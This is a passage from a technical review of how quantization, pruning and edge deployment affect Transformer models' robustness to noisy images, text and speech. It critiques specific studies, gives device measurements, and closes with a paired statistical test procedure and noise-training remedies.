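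The adapter may not be repairing rounding damage at all. On ResNet-50, it raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.7% to 27.0%, although rounding had lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points, so most of the gain must come from further training of the classifier. Adding the adapter to the full-precision DeiT-small would show how much of the lower-precision version's 2.7-point gain also comes from this training, but Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

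### Fewer bits or fewer parameters?

A model that must fit in about 25 megabytes could be either DeiT-small at 4 bits or DeiT-tiny at full precision. DeiT-tiny has a quarter as many parameters and takes about 22 megabytes. It scores 72.2% on clean images, 6.8 points below the 4-bit DeiT-small.

DeiT-tiny probably does worse on corrupted images too. In Tian and colleagues' tests, it scored 13.0 points lower than the full-precision DeiT-small on average over all of ImageNet-C. The largest loss from rounding in *Recti-Q* is 5.6 points, for a corruption chosen because it did the most harm. The two studies weren't designed for this comparison, but the difference is large. At this size, removing parameters seems to do far more damage than storing them at 4 bits.

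### Language models with typing errors and reworded prompts

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) reports the test of language models that comes closest to everyday typing. The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on trivia questions altered in 15 ways, each at two intensities. The alterations included missing letters, letters from neighboring keys, swapped letters ("teh" for "the"), emojis, slang and single words in another language. The accuracy of versions quantized with five 4-bit methods stayed close to the original model's.

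Ayadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that quantization makes language models more robust. The improvement they found is in the models' uncertainty, not their accuracy. They measured the chance that a model is less certain about a randomly chosen wrong answer than about a randomly chosen right one. Three of the 4-bit methods improved this score on disturbed questions, which could help an assistant decide when to ask the user to repeat a question.

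Fang and colleagues, who introduced the relative robustness score, tested 12 code-generating models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They changed the prompts in three ways: capitalizing up to five letters, replacing some words with synonyms, and translating the prompt into German and back. The capitals and synonyms are random, and the procedure doesn't search for changes that defeat the model, so the results are more informative about noise than about attacks, although Fang and colleagues call the changes adversarial attacks.

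The programming problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and a stricter version of each. Twelve models, four test sets and three changes make 144 comparisons, but the three StarCoder models produced no output on HumanEval, which leaves 126. The quantized model lost fewer points in 65 of these (51.6%), the original lost fewer in 54 (42.9%), and they tied in seven.

The 65 to 54 split is not evidence that quantization helps. If a fair coin decided the 119 comparisons that weren't ties, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. Even this calculation makes the split look more significant than it is, because it treats the comparisons as independent. The stricter test sets reuse the same problems with more checks, so the number of independent comparisons is closer to 63.

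The paper's conclusion says instead that quantized models did better in 59.7% of cases. That percentage matches the results for the MBPP problems alone, where the quantized model did better in 43 of 72 comparisons. On HumanEval, the original model did better in 29 comparisons and the quantized model in 22.

Fang and colleagues suggest that quantization makes models with up to about 3 billion parameters more robust, but often doesn't do so for those above 7 billion. On MBPP, quantization helped the smallest Llama model in all six comparisons and harmed the 8-billion-parameter one in all six. But it also helped the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in all six, so size can't be the whole explanation.

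They also compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions with the originals on the prompts translated through German. The 8-bit version was the most robust for five models, the original for four and the 4-bit version for two. For the twelfth, the two quantized versions did about equally well. On undisturbed prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.36% at 8 bits and 1.19% at 4 bits.

### Noise in the weights

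In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues left the prompts unchanged and added random numbers to the models' weights. With little noise, the original and quantized models did about equally well. With more noise, most of the originals failed while their quantized versions kept working. CodeGen-2B was an exception, as its original version did better than the quantized one.

This result concerns faults in the model, not noise in its input, and it may not show that quantized weights tolerate faults. The program added noise only to parameters that can receive gradients, the signals used to adjust weights in training. The quantization library stores rounded weights in a form that normally doesn't receive gradients. If the program skipped those weights, it added less noise to the quantized models than to the unquantized ones.

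### Text classifiers under attack

The most striking gains in robustness appear in tests with deliberate attacks. In *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024) reduced BERT and DistilBERT to 8-bit precision after training. The BERT file shrank from 418 to 173 megabytes, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.1% to 93.5%. They then used three attack programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until the label changes. One program changed "a refreshingly novel ride" to "a refreshfully novel twit".

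The table gives accuracy on the altered reviews.

| Attack | BERT | BERT, 8 bits | DistilBERT | DistilBERT, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 6.0% | 27.0% | 3.7% | 27.0% |
| PSO | 7.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| PWWS | 12.0% | 55.7% | 14.2% | 45.5% |

With a second data set of short emotional messages included, quantization raised accuracy under attack by an average of 18.7 points. Neshaei and colleagues conclude that quantization makes the models less sensitive to input changes.

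A simpler explanation is that the attacks were aimed at the original model. The researchers tested both the original and the quantized version on the same altered texts, which they had apparently built against the original. Such attacks typically stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just across the original model's decision boundary. Rounding the weights moves that boundary slightly, so some of the texts end up back on the correct side. Almost any small change to the weights could have this effect.

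An attacker with access to the quantized model could reuse the texts that still fool it and search for new ones to replace those that don't. Its accuracy under a direct TextFooler attack should therefore be no higher than 27%, and probably lower. The test also helps with a question that Xu and colleagues left open when an 8-bit BERT withstood a word-replacement attack much better than the original. Most of TextFooler's replacements still work after rounding, so the quantized and original models seem to share most of their weaknesses.

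Neshaei and colleagues also compared quantization with adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy against TextFooler on the emotional messages from 2.0% to 5.3%, while quantization raised it to 19.9%. If only the quantized model faced attacks made against another model, the comparison is strongly biased toward quantization.

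### Rounding during training

AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024), in *QGen*, tested whether quantization-aware training helps on corrupted images, as the argument that rounding acts as a regularizer would predict. They used convolutional networks, so the results apply only indirectly to Transformers. Their measure is the loss on corrupted test images minus the loss on the training images, and a smaller gap counts as better. Here are the gaps for two networks at the highest severity:

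| Network and corruption | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 5.13 | 5.00 | 5.34 | 7.83 |
| ResNet-50, low contrast | 4.69 | 4.39 | 3.67 | 4.91 |
| MobileNetV2, Gaussian noise | 7.00 | 5.82 | 6.42 | 7.12 |
| MobileNetV2, low contrast | 5.41 | 4.88 | 6.51 | 6.59 |

The 8-bit networks have smaller gaps than the originals in all four rows. At 4 bits, whether the gap is smaller depends on the network and the corruption, and at 2 bits every gap is larger than the original's.

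Extra training may explain the advantage at 8 bits. The originals are pretrained networks from a public library, while the quantized versions started from the same weights and trained for another 120 passes through the data. In the same paper, DeiT-tiny's accuracy on clean images rose from 71.4% to 75.5% after 8-bit quantization, a gain that rounding alone could hardly produce. When AskariHemmat and colleagues trained 243 small networks at each precision on CIFAR-10 with matching settings, average accuracy was almost identical, at 88.0% for 8-bit networks and 88.1% for full-precision ones.

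A worse model can also have a smaller gap. At 2 bits, those small networks had a smaller gap than at full precision (0.22 against 0.30), but their loss on clean test images was higher (0.45 against 0.41). The gap shrank because they fitted their training data less well. A more extreme case is an 8-bit MobileNet trained on CIFAR-100, another collection of small images. Its gap is between 0.022 and 0.025 for all 15 corruptions, from a slight change in brightness to heavy blur. A network that responds so little to changes in its input has probably failed to learn the task.

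### Recognizing unfamiliar images

A camera may also capture objects that its model was not trained to recognize. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether quantized vision Transformers can still detect images of such objects. They mixed ImageNet photographs with images from other collections, such as textures and wildlife, and treated a low top probability as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. The detection score reflects both how many unfamiliar images a model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Random guessing would score about 17.5 out of 100.

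The paper rounds both weights and activations after training. The table gives clean accuracy for four models of the same size and, where reported, how far the detection score fell with weights and activations at 4 bits. ImageNet-22k is a larger collection that includes ordinary ImageNet.

| Model and training images | 32 bits | Both at 8 bits | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 8-bit weights, 4-bit activations | Both at 4 bits | Fall in detection score |
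|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ImageNet | 79.8% | 79.7% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 67.9% | |
| DeiT3, ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% | 66.9% | 12.0 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22k | 82.7% | 82.6% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 65.3% | 19.2 |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k | 81.3% | 81.2% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 15.0 |

At 8 bits, clean accuracy hardly changes. At 4 bits, rounding the activations lowers it about as much as rounding the weights, and rounding both lowers it by 12 to 17 points. A test on clean inputs would reveal losses this large, whereas most of the problem with the 4-bit DeiT-small in *Recti-Q* did not show up in its clean score.

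Models pretrained on the larger collection lost more of their ability to detect unfamiliar images. ViT lost 15.0 points with ImageNet-22k and 9.5 without it. Kuang and Wong suggest that large-scale pretraining makes a model more sensitive to rounding and that varied, altered training images may protect it. The paired models also trained for different lengths of time, and the DeiT3 models differed in how their training images were altered, so the size of the collection may not be the cause. At 4 bits, the ViT with more pretraining data was still 2.1 points better.

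### Why the findings differ

The number of bits explains part of the disagreement, but the rounding method can matter just as much. Kuang and Wong tested DeiT-small with 4-bit weights, as did Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 5.0 points in one study and 0.9 in the other. The gap likely comes from the different quantizers and the parts of the model that *Recti-Q* kept at higher precision. The 8-bit activations can't explain it, since rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

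The quantization method doesn't explain the contrast between images and text, because HQQ, which made DeiT-small more fragile, was also among the five methods that left Llama 3's accuracy on misspelled questions almost unchanged. Llama 3 has about 360 times as many parameters, which may make it less sensitive to rounding errors. The noise was also stronger in the image test. Severe image corruption halves DeiT-small's accuracy even before quantization, whereas a few typing errors leave most questions easy to read. Testing a 4-bit language model with 1 billion parameters on heavily misspelled input would give a closer comparison and a better indication of what happens on a phone.

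## What does fragility to noise mean on phones, robots and other small devices?

On small devices, limits on memory, speed and power often rule out the models that cope best with noise. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) ran three sizes of Whisper on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The tiny and base versions took at most about 0.6 seconds to process each second of audio. The small version took 1.05 to 1.9 seconds, so it would fall further behind a live speaker the longer they talked. Choosing a smaller model for speed can reduce accuracy much more in noisy places than in quiet ones. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, using Whisper base instead of Whisper small raised the error rate by 1.1 points on clear audiobooks and by 8.4 points on recordings from places such as buses and cafés.

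The devices that need small models also tend to receive poor input. Typing errors, camera shake, background sound, rain on the lens and cheap camera sensors that gather little light all degrade it. If the connection fails, the device can't pass a difficult case to a larger model in a data center. The device may also add noise itself, as in the Raspberry Pi recordings, which picked up slight fan noise. No words went missing, but the speech was played at 80 to 90 decibels, much louder than ordinary conversation.

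### Memory, heat and speed

The table gives measured limits for three kinds of model. For speech models, speed is processing time divided by audio length, so a value above 1 is too slow for live use.

| Device | Model | Memory | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP32-S3 microcontroller | Speech, 13 million parameters, 8 bits | 14 MB for the weights | 1.97 | Not reported |
| Jetson Orin Nano board | Whisper medium, 769 million, 16 bits | 5.3 GB while running | 1.05 | 4.3 W above idle |
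| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion, 4 bits | Under 1 GB for the weights | 40 tokens per second, then 24 | Not reported |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion, 4 bits | Under 1 GB for the weights | 12 tokens per second, then 10 | 1.5 W, screen off |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI chip | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion, 4 bits | Under 1 GB for the weights | 7 tokens per second | 1.9 W |

The first row comes from *Oído*, in which Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026) ran a speech recognizer on a chip that costs about five dollars. Their model is a Conformer, a Transformer with added convolutions. It doesn't fit in the chip's 8 megabytes of working memory, so most of its weights stay in flash storage, which the chip reads at only 32 megabytes per second. The chip transcribes live speech in 0.64-second pieces and must read every weight again for each piece. With 5 megabytes of weights in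 working memory, read at 89 megabytes per second, and 9 in flash, reading alone takes 5/89 + 9/32 = 0.34 seconds. That is over half the time available, so fewer or smaller weights would make transcription on such a chip faster.

Phones have more memory but overheat. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model for the same long essay 20 times in a row on each device. The iPhone lost about 40% of its peak speed. The Raspberry Pi's speed stayed steady, but it takes 72 seconds to produce a 500-token reply. The paper's power figure for the Pi is probably too low, since it lists 3.5 watts for the same computer when idle. Running a model locally can also drain the battery faster than using a remote one. In a text-polishing test, *EnerInfer* (2026) found that local processing drew at least 1.38 times as much phone power as sending the text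 to the cloud. Running the model twice, first to correct typing errors and then to answer, would produce more heat and take longer.

Tummalapalli and colleagues didn't score the essays or add typing errors to the prompt, so their study doesn't show how noise affects accuracy. Repairs also have to be small once a device is in use. One attraction of an adapter like the one in *Recti-Q* is that it is small enough for a manufacturer to send over the air.

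### Speech models on a Jetson board

*Deep Learning Models in Speech Recognition* (Chakravarty, 2024) measured both energy use and accuracy on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory. The test used 70 short clips from LibriSpeech, 328 seconds in total, with and without white noise (a steady hiss) added by software. The table shows the models for which the paper gives error rates both with and without noise. All ran at 16-bit precision.

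| Model | Parameters (millions) | Energy (joules) | Error rate, clean | Error rate, noisy | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 67 | 8.9% | 40.0% | 31.1 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 155 | 7.4% | 28.8% | 21.4 |
| WavLM base | 94 | 25 | 12.6% | 63.9% | 51.3 |
| Distil-Whisper small | 166 | 251 | 3.4% | 17.1% | 13.7 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 515 | 5.0% | 18.8% | 13.8 |
| HuBERT large | 315 | 47 | 2.4% | 10.7% | 8.3 |
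| Distil-Whisper large | 756 | 825 | 3.9% | 12.3% | 8.4 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 1,471 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 10.6 |

Among the four Whisper models, noise increases errors less with each step up in size. Of the two Distil-Whisper models, the small one is more accurate on clean speech but less accurate in noise, so someone who tested only clean speech would choose it for its accuracy as well as its size. All the error rates fit a total of 919 words, which means that the small model made 31 errors on clean speech and the large one 36. In noise, the small model made 157 and the large one 113.

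Across different designs, larger models aren't always more robust to noise. HuBERT large has less than half as many parameters as Whisper medium and uses about a thirtieth of the energy, yet it makes the fewest errors in noise. WavLM base has more than twice as many parameters as Whisper tiny but gets nearly two-thirds of the words wrong. Chakravarty also counts wav2vec2 large, which is the same size as HuBERT large, among the less robust models. These results are for white noise, and the paper doesn't give its strength relative to the speech, so HuBERT's lead may not hold for other kinds of noise, such as the noise in a café.

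Storing the Whisper weights at 8 bits instead of 16 changed the error rates in noise by between −1.0 and +1.9 points. The two smallest models made more word errors and the two largest made fewer, but each difference was only 4 to 17 words, which is weak evidence of any effect. The 8-bit versions used less memory, but three of the four used slightly to considerably more energy. Memory use also fell less than model size did. Whisper tiny has 5% of Whisper medium's parameters but took 4.0 gigabytes while running, compared with 5.3 for medium, presumably because the supporting software takes up most of that space.

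Many studies of models for edge devices do not test them on noisy input. In *Quantization for OpenAI's Whisper Models*, Andreyev (2025) reports that quantization made a Whisper model 45% smaller and 19% faster without loss of accuracy, but tested it on LibriSpeech recordings with no added noise.

### A five-dollar chip in a noisy café

Newer measurements show that a very small model can beat larger ones in noise. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez added real background sounds and simulated echoes to 300 LibriSpeech recordings, then compared their Conformer with two small models built for laptops and phones. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, the speech is about three times as powerful as the noise. Babble noise is four other people talking at once.

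| Condition | Conformer, 13 million | Moonshine tiny, 27 million | Whisper tiny, 39 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Car, 5 decibels | 3.6% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Cafeteria, 5 decibels | 9.5% | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| Babble, 5 decibels | 27.6% | 37.3% | 35.9% |
| Strong echo | 16.0% | 28.6% | 22.5% |
| Average of 14 conditions | 8.4% | 12.2% | 12.1% |

The smallest model has the lowest error rate in every row. Babble adds 24.1 points to its error rate and 30.3 to Whisper tiny's. Its error rate grows by a larger factor, however, 7.9 compared with 6.4, because it starts lower. The test probably favors the Conformer somewhat, since the recordings are audiobooks and its training data likely included others from the same collection. Car noise hardly affects any of the three models, while competing voices greatly increase the errors of all three.

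The version in the table is too slow for conversation. It waits until the speaker has finished, and the text of a 3.7-second command appears about seven seconds later. Processing the sound in pieces saves time, but the model then can't use what comes after each piece. In a version trained with added noise, working in pieces of 1.28 seconds raised the error rate by 1.4 points on clear speech and by 2.8 points on average over the 14 conditions, so it adds more errors when there is noise.

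Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez later reached real-time speed by halving the number of time steps, thinning the first layers and storing most weights at 4 bits. The more accurate of their two fast models shows the final text 0.43 seconds after the chip detects the end of speech. Its error rate is 3.8 points higher than the slow version's on LibriSpeech's clearer recordings and 9.2 points higher on the harder ones. The larger increase on harder recordings suggests that the fast model has lost some robustness, although difficult recordings aren't the same as noisy ones. The fast model was not included in the noise tests, so the figures in the table don't apply to the version a manufacturer would want to use.

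### Fault detection and routing

Small models also monitor sensors in robots and machines. *Lightweight Transformer Models for On-Device Fault Detection* (Patel, 2026) compares small versions of BERT with older methods on three public data sets. Patel wrote the sensor readings out as text, each with its name and value, so that a language model could process them. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults the model finds.

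| Model | Size | Time per case | Jet engines | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.5 MB | 0.002 ms | 87.9% | 83.3% |
| TinyBERT, four layers | 55 MB | 18 ms | 87.8% | 0% |
| TinyBERT, four layers, 8 bits | 41 MB | 17 ms | 86.9% | 15.4% |
| DistilBERT | 255 MB | 138 ms | 87.6% | 48.7% |

On the simulated jet engines, TinyBERT matches XGBoost but is 110 times as large and takes 9,000 times as long. On the second data set, where only 3.4% of cases are faults, TinyBERT detects none of them. On the third, from semiconductor manufacturing, no method scores above 13.6%.

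Patel also combined two Transformers. The 8-bit TinyBERT classifies every case first, and DistilBERT reclassifies those where TinyBERT's top probability is below 70%. On the jet engines, TinyBERT's answer is used in 97.9% of cases, the average time is 19.5 milliseconds, and the score is 87.6%. That is seven times as fast as DistilBERT alone, but the ordinary four-layer TinyBERT is slightly faster and scores slightly higher by itself. The combination also needs 296 megabytes to hold both models. Patel chose the 70% threshold on the test data, which may make the result look better than it is, and measured the times on a cloud service.

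The benchmark doesn't test added noise, which could upset the routing in two ways. If noise makes TinyBERT less certain, more cases will go to the slower DistilBERT. Sending 30% of cases there would raise the average time to about 58 milliseconds. Noise could also make TinyBERT confidently wrong, and those cases would never reach DistilBERT. Du and colleagues found that compressed BERT models tend to be overconfident on examples with superficial cues, so the second possibility is worth testing.

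### When the chip itself is noisy

Analog chips save energy by doing arithmetic with physical quantities. In one design, each weight is the conductance of a memory cell and each input is a voltage. The current through the cell is the product of the two, and the currents add up on a shared wire. Photonic chips do the same with light, using tiny rings that let through a set fraction of it. The cells and rings don't match their intended values exactly, so the chip can misclassify even a sharp photograph.

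Averaging several photographs removes part of the camera noise, because that noise changes from one photograph to the next. Averaging doesn't help with a manufacturing error in a weight, which stays the same for every photograph. Other hardware errors drift with temperature or fluctuate from moment to moment.

In the conference paper *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) simulated an analog memory chip running a small vision Transformer. They found that errors in the weights disturb attention most in the last four of the model's twelve layers. Ordinary noise-aware training adds random errors to the weights during training so that the model learns to tolerate them. ABNAT also trains the noisy model to reproduce the attention fractions and output probabilities of a noise-free copy. The table shows accuracy on small images from 100 classes.

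| Weight noise | No noise training | Ordinary noise training | ABNAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| 10% | 64.3% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| 15% | 10.1% | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 58.9% | 70.1% |

Training a model for heavy noise can make it perform worse when there is none. When Yao and colleagues trained at 20% noise and then ran the model without noise, it scored 69.6% after ordinary noise training and 79.3% after ABNAT, both well below the untreated model's score at 5% noise. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) also found noisy training to be the most effective defense, but only if the noise in training matches the noise in use. Temperature changes make that match hard to guarantee.

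*Light-Bound Transformers* (Chen, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) trains models for photonic chips to preserve the ranking of attention scores under noise. If the highest score leads another by *m*, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that noise reverses their order is Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1.645σ keeps that chance at 5%, and the training penalizes smaller leads. The method also corrects the normalization step for the variance that noise adds.

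Chen and colleagues expect manufacturing errors of 5% to 10% after calibration. Errors of that size lowered their vision Transformer's accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.1 points, even without special training. Errors of 40% cut it from 97.9% to 50.7%. Their method restored accuracy to 91.4%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 90.8%, so the new techniques contributed little of the recovery.

Chen and colleagues' formula also helps to show how hardware noise and input noise combine. If the errors are independent, the variance of a sum of products is

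Var = Σ *xᵢ*² *wᵢ*² (σ²_laser + σ²_manufacturing + σ²_heat)

where each σ is a relative error. With 5% for the laser and 10% for each of the others, every product is off by √(0.05² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 15%. Suppose that a poor camera adds an independent error of 20% to each input. The total is then about √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 25%, which is less than the sum of the two.

Chip noise and camera noise together can still cause more wrong answers than the sum of what each causes alone. For example, if a single product should equal 1 and the answer changes when it falls below 0.5, chip noise alone causes a mistake 0.04% of the time, camera noise alone 0.6%, and both together 2.3%. A chip that passes its test on clean pictures and a model that passes a noise test on a server could therefore fail when used together. Neither the photonic study nor the analog study tested this, because both used pictures without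 added noise.

### How one error travels through a system

On a small device, a model usually works as part of a chain of programs. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) describes an offline voice assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5. One program detects speech, the recognizer Vosk turns it into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. If someone in a noisy kitchen says "don't turn the heater off" and Vosk misses the first word, the language model receives "turn the heater off", a sensible request with no sign that the sound was poor. Robustness to typing errors does not help here, because nothing is misspelled.

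Small word error rates also add up over a command. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez measured word error rates of 9.1% on clear speech and 24.7% in cafeteria noise at 5 decibels for a small Vosk model, which is not a Transformer. If errors were independent, a five-word command would be transcribed correctly 62% of the time in clear speech and 24% in the noise. With their 13-million-parameter Conformer, the figures would be 84% and 61%. Errors tend to cluster, so more commands would probably be transcribed correctly than these figures suggest, and some wrong words do no harm.

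Recognition errors have more serious consequences if the text controls a machine. In *NAVIR* (2026), a Raspberry Pi with a brain-inspired chip recognizes spoken commands from sound and video, then sends them to a robot arm in real time. A user who reads a wrong reply can ask again, but if the system mistakes "right" for "left", the arm moves the wrong way before the user can correct it.

The same thing can happen with vision. For example, a delivery robot's small image classifier might label a "no entry" sign "one way" because the lens is wet. If the classifier passes on only this label, the planner treats it as correct and plots a route down the street, even if the map, route planning and motor control all work correctly. If the classifier also reports a 55% probability for the label, the planner can slow the robot down and check the sign again.

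Taking several pictures of the same scene helps only if the model's errors differ between them. If the model misreads each picture 20% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five pictures is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But a raindrop on the lens spoils all five in the same way, and the vote may be no better than a single picture.

### Laboratory tests and devices in use

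Most evidence about accuracy in noise, including ImageNet-C and the typing-error tests, comes from tests run on servers with simulated disturbances. Tests on real devices mostly measure speed, memory and power. Chakravarty ran the noisy speech test on the board, but software had added the noise to the files beforehand. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez timed their models on the chip but measured accuracy with a copy of the program on another computer. For the slow version, the chip and the copy gave identical transcripts for only 22 of 27 clips, though the others usually differed by a single word. Chen and colleagues based their simulation partly on measurements of real photonic components, while Yao and colleagues simulated the whole chip.

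None of these studies followed a device through weeks of ordinary use or compared a compressed model with its original on customers' devices. Adding noise to a finished recording leaves out much of what happens in real use, where people raise their voices in loud rooms, microphones distort loud sounds, and a phone's software filters the signal before the model receives it. Gandhi and colleagues' distilled Whisper stayed close to the original's accuracy in simulated pub noise, but the gap was wider on recordings from noisy places, though its training data may be the reason.

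## How can a small model be tested and hardened before it is deployed?

Developers can test a compressed model by running it and the original on the same inputs, with and without the noise the device will encounter, and checking whether noise widens the performance gap between them. Training on noisy data is the best-supported remedy, while cleaning the input first can do more harm than the noise. Hardening a model against one kind of noise often helps little with another, so the test should include at least one kind left out of training.

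### A test procedure

1. Collect noise from the device's real conditions, such as speech recorded through its own microphone in a kitchen, or pictures its camera takes at dusk. If only simulated noise is available, match its strength to a few real recordings.
2. Prepare a clean and a noisy version of each input. For real recordings, the same speaker can repeat each command in a quiet room. Discard inputs so badly disturbed that a person can't tell the right answer.
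3. Run both models on exactly the same files. Test the compressed model in the version that customers will get, with its final precision and any token reduction switched on.
4. Compute the excess loss separately for each severity as well as on average.
5. Repeat the test with freshly drawn noise and, if the budget allows, repeat the compression itself with several random seeds.

It helps to decide in advance how much excess loss is acceptable. Fifteen kinds of noise at five severities give 75 comparisons, and about four of them would look significant at the usual 5% level even if compression had no effect.

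### A paired comparison on 2,000 noisy inputs

Suppose the original and compressed models process the same 2,000 noisy inputs. On most of them, both models are right or both are wrong, so those inputs don't help determine which model is better. Only the original is right on 120 inputs, and only the compressed model is right on 80. The original is therefore right on 40 more inputs, which makes its accuracy 2 percentage points higher.

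If the models were equally good, each of the 200 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The lead divided by its standard deviation is then

z = (120 − 80) / √(120 + 80) = 2.8

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the two models had scored 70% and 68% on separate sets of 2,000 inputs, the 2-point gap would give a z of only 1.4.

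This result shows that the compressed model is worse than the original on noisy input, but the gap may be as large on clean input. Suppose that on the clean versions, only the original is right on 90 inputs and only the compressed model is right on 60, a gap of 1.5 points. The excess loss is then 0.5 points. If the clean and noisy gaps vary independently, its standard error is √(200 + 150) / 2,000, or about 0.9 points, so there is no evidence of extra fragility. If each model were instead the only one right on 60 clean inputs, the clean gap would be zero, the excess loss 2 points and z about 2.2.

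A more exact method subtracts the original model's clean-to-noisy change from the compressed model's for each input, then calculates the standard error from the spread of these 2,000 differences. At the disagreement rates in the first case, detecting an excess loss of 1 point at two standard errors would take about 7,000 inputs. None of these calculations covers variation between training runs, so the compression itself needs repeating.

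### How far to prune: guidelines from 2021

*Lost in Pruning* used a test of this kind to develop rules for how much of a network to remove. The study defines a network's prune potential as the largest share of its parameters that pruning with retraining can remove without adding more than 0.5 points of error. It measured prune potential only in convolutional networks, using clean images and images with medium-severity corruption.

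| Network and images | Weights removed, clean | Weights removed, corrupted | Filters removed, clean | Filters removed, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

On clean images, VGG16 and WRN16-8 both seem to need only 2% of their weights. On corrupted images, VGG16 needs 19% and WRN16-8 about 4%, so a designer can't tell from clean images alone which model will tolerate heavy pruning. Under three kinds of pixel noise, ResNet20's prune potential fell almost to zero, which means only that even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

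The paper's guidelines are to leave a network unpruned if unexpected shifts may occur in use, to prune moderately if the developers know some of the shifts, and to prune fully only if they can account for all of them during training. The guidelines also include adding altered images to the retraining data. Applied strictly, the first rule would forbid pruning on almost any phone. Still, it is sensible to prune less when less is known about the shifts, and Nguyen and Cheung's results for pruned vision Transformers on Cityscapes are consistent with this. If a vision Transformer needs a large cut in computation, prune-then-merge can avoid the heaviest pruning.

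### Training on noise

The simplest remedy is to add noise to some of the training data. This changes the model's weights but not their number, so the finished model is no larger or slower. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) fine-tuned a vision Transformer with about 86 million parameters for 30 passes through ImageNet. After every five clean passes, they added noise to every image for one pass.

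They explain the benefit with an approximation. If each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the upward and downward changes cancel to first order, which leaves

average noisy loss ≈ clean loss + (σ² / 2) × Σ ∂²(loss) / ∂*xᵢ*²

The sum measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the pixels *xᵢ* change. Training on noise therefore favors a model whose loss stays flat around each image. The table compares training on noise with AugMix, which blends each image with altered copies of itself; lower figures are better.

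| Training | Clean error | Mean corruption error | The same, without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.1% | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| With Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| With impulse noise | 20.0% | 67.7 | 65.7 |
| AugMix | 17.8% | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| AugMix with Gaussian noise | 17.5% | 60.8 | 59.7 |

Training with Gaussian noise lowers the corruption error by 3.4 and takes almost no extra time. AugMix lowers it by 7.1 but needs more computation, and combining the two works best. Results are averages over five seeds, with standard errors of at most 0.4. For a convolutional ResNet-50, impulse noise worked better than Gaussian noise, so augmentation tuned on one architecture may not suit another.

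The strength of the noisy training steps also matters. Wiemann and colleagues scale these steps relative to the last clean ones. In a convolutional network trained on small images, raising the scale from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered the corruption error from 47.2 to 43.5 but raised the clean error from 25.0% to 26.9%. How much clean accuracy a developer should give up depends on how often the device's input will be noisy.

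None of these models was compressed. Tian and colleagues provide the best evidence that noise training also helps smaller Transformers. Their noise-trained DeiT-S outperformed an ordinary model four times its size on corrupted images. For pruned networks, *Lost in Pruning* included nine kinds of corruption in training and retraining. This brought ResNet20's prune potential for weights back to about 85% on average, but it remained much lower for some corruptions left out of training.

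### Noise that was missing from training

A model hardened against one disturbance may still fail under another because the two can require opposite corrections. For example, averaging neighboring pixels removes grain, but it also removes more of the fine detail that a blurred picture already lacks. Training at only one severity can cause a similar problem. If a model is trained on noise strong enough to prepare it for a dark room, it may learn to ignore details that it needs in daylight.

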